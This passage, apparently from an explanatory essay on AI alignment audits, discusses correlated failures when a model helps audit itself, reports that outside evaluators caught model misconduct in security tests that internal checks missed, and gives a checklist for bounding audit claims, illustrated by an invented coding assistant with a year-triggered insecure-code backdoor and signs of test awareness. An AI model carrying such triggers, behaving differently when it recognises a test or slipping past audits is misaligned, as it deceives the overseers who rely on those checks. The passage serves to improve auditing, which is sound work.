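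Each of the four supporting arguments alone is said to show, at most, that such misalignment is "unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. Suppose two arguments would each wrongly reassure Anthropic 20% of the time. Both would do so only 4% of the time if they fail independently, but up to 20% of the time if their failures share a cause. A shared cause is plausible here because Mythos 5 was both the judge and one of the two investigators in the September audit, and the other investigator was a variant of it. A blind spot shared by Anthropic's models could affect both the newer model's behaviour and the audit of it.

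Evidence from outside the audit also affects the overall rating. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. In the August report, it said that recent disclosures about its models' conduct in security tests had made it less certain. Outside evaluators had caught those cases, which Anthropic's internal evaluations had missed.

### A checklist for a bounded audit claim

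The proposed checklist below combines the chip practices with the statistics above. The example continues the invented audit of a coding assistant, in which auditors gave the assistant 500 coding tasks, each in 21 versions, one for each year from 2015 to 2035. The versions of a task are nearly identical, so the auditors count each task as one independent test.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
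| The claim, and what would have refuted it | A year in a one-off request does not lead to insecure code. One confirmed case would have refuted this. |
| The exact version and its safeguards | The final version, with the safeguards that customers will have |
| The stopping criteria, and when the auditors wrote them | All cells for one-off requests checked by two methods. Written before the audit and not changed since. |
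| What the auditors examined, and how they chose it | 500 tasks drawn at random from customers' requests, with consent |
| What they left out | Agent sessions, and triggers other than years |
| How often their checks catch a known fault | The probe flagged 60% of insecure answers in copies with planted triggers, and 1% of secure answers in unaltered copies |
| The result, with its bound | No confirmed cases. The rate is below 3/(0.6 × 500), or 1% of such tasks, with 95% confidence. |
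| Signs that the model recognised the test | Activations suggested awareness of a test in 50 tasks. The auditors report those separately. |
| Who did the work, and what others can repeat | An outside team that the developer paid. Other auditors can obtain the prompts on request. |
| The decision it supports, and what would reopen it | Release for one-off requests only. Further training, new tools or a reported case reopens the audit. |
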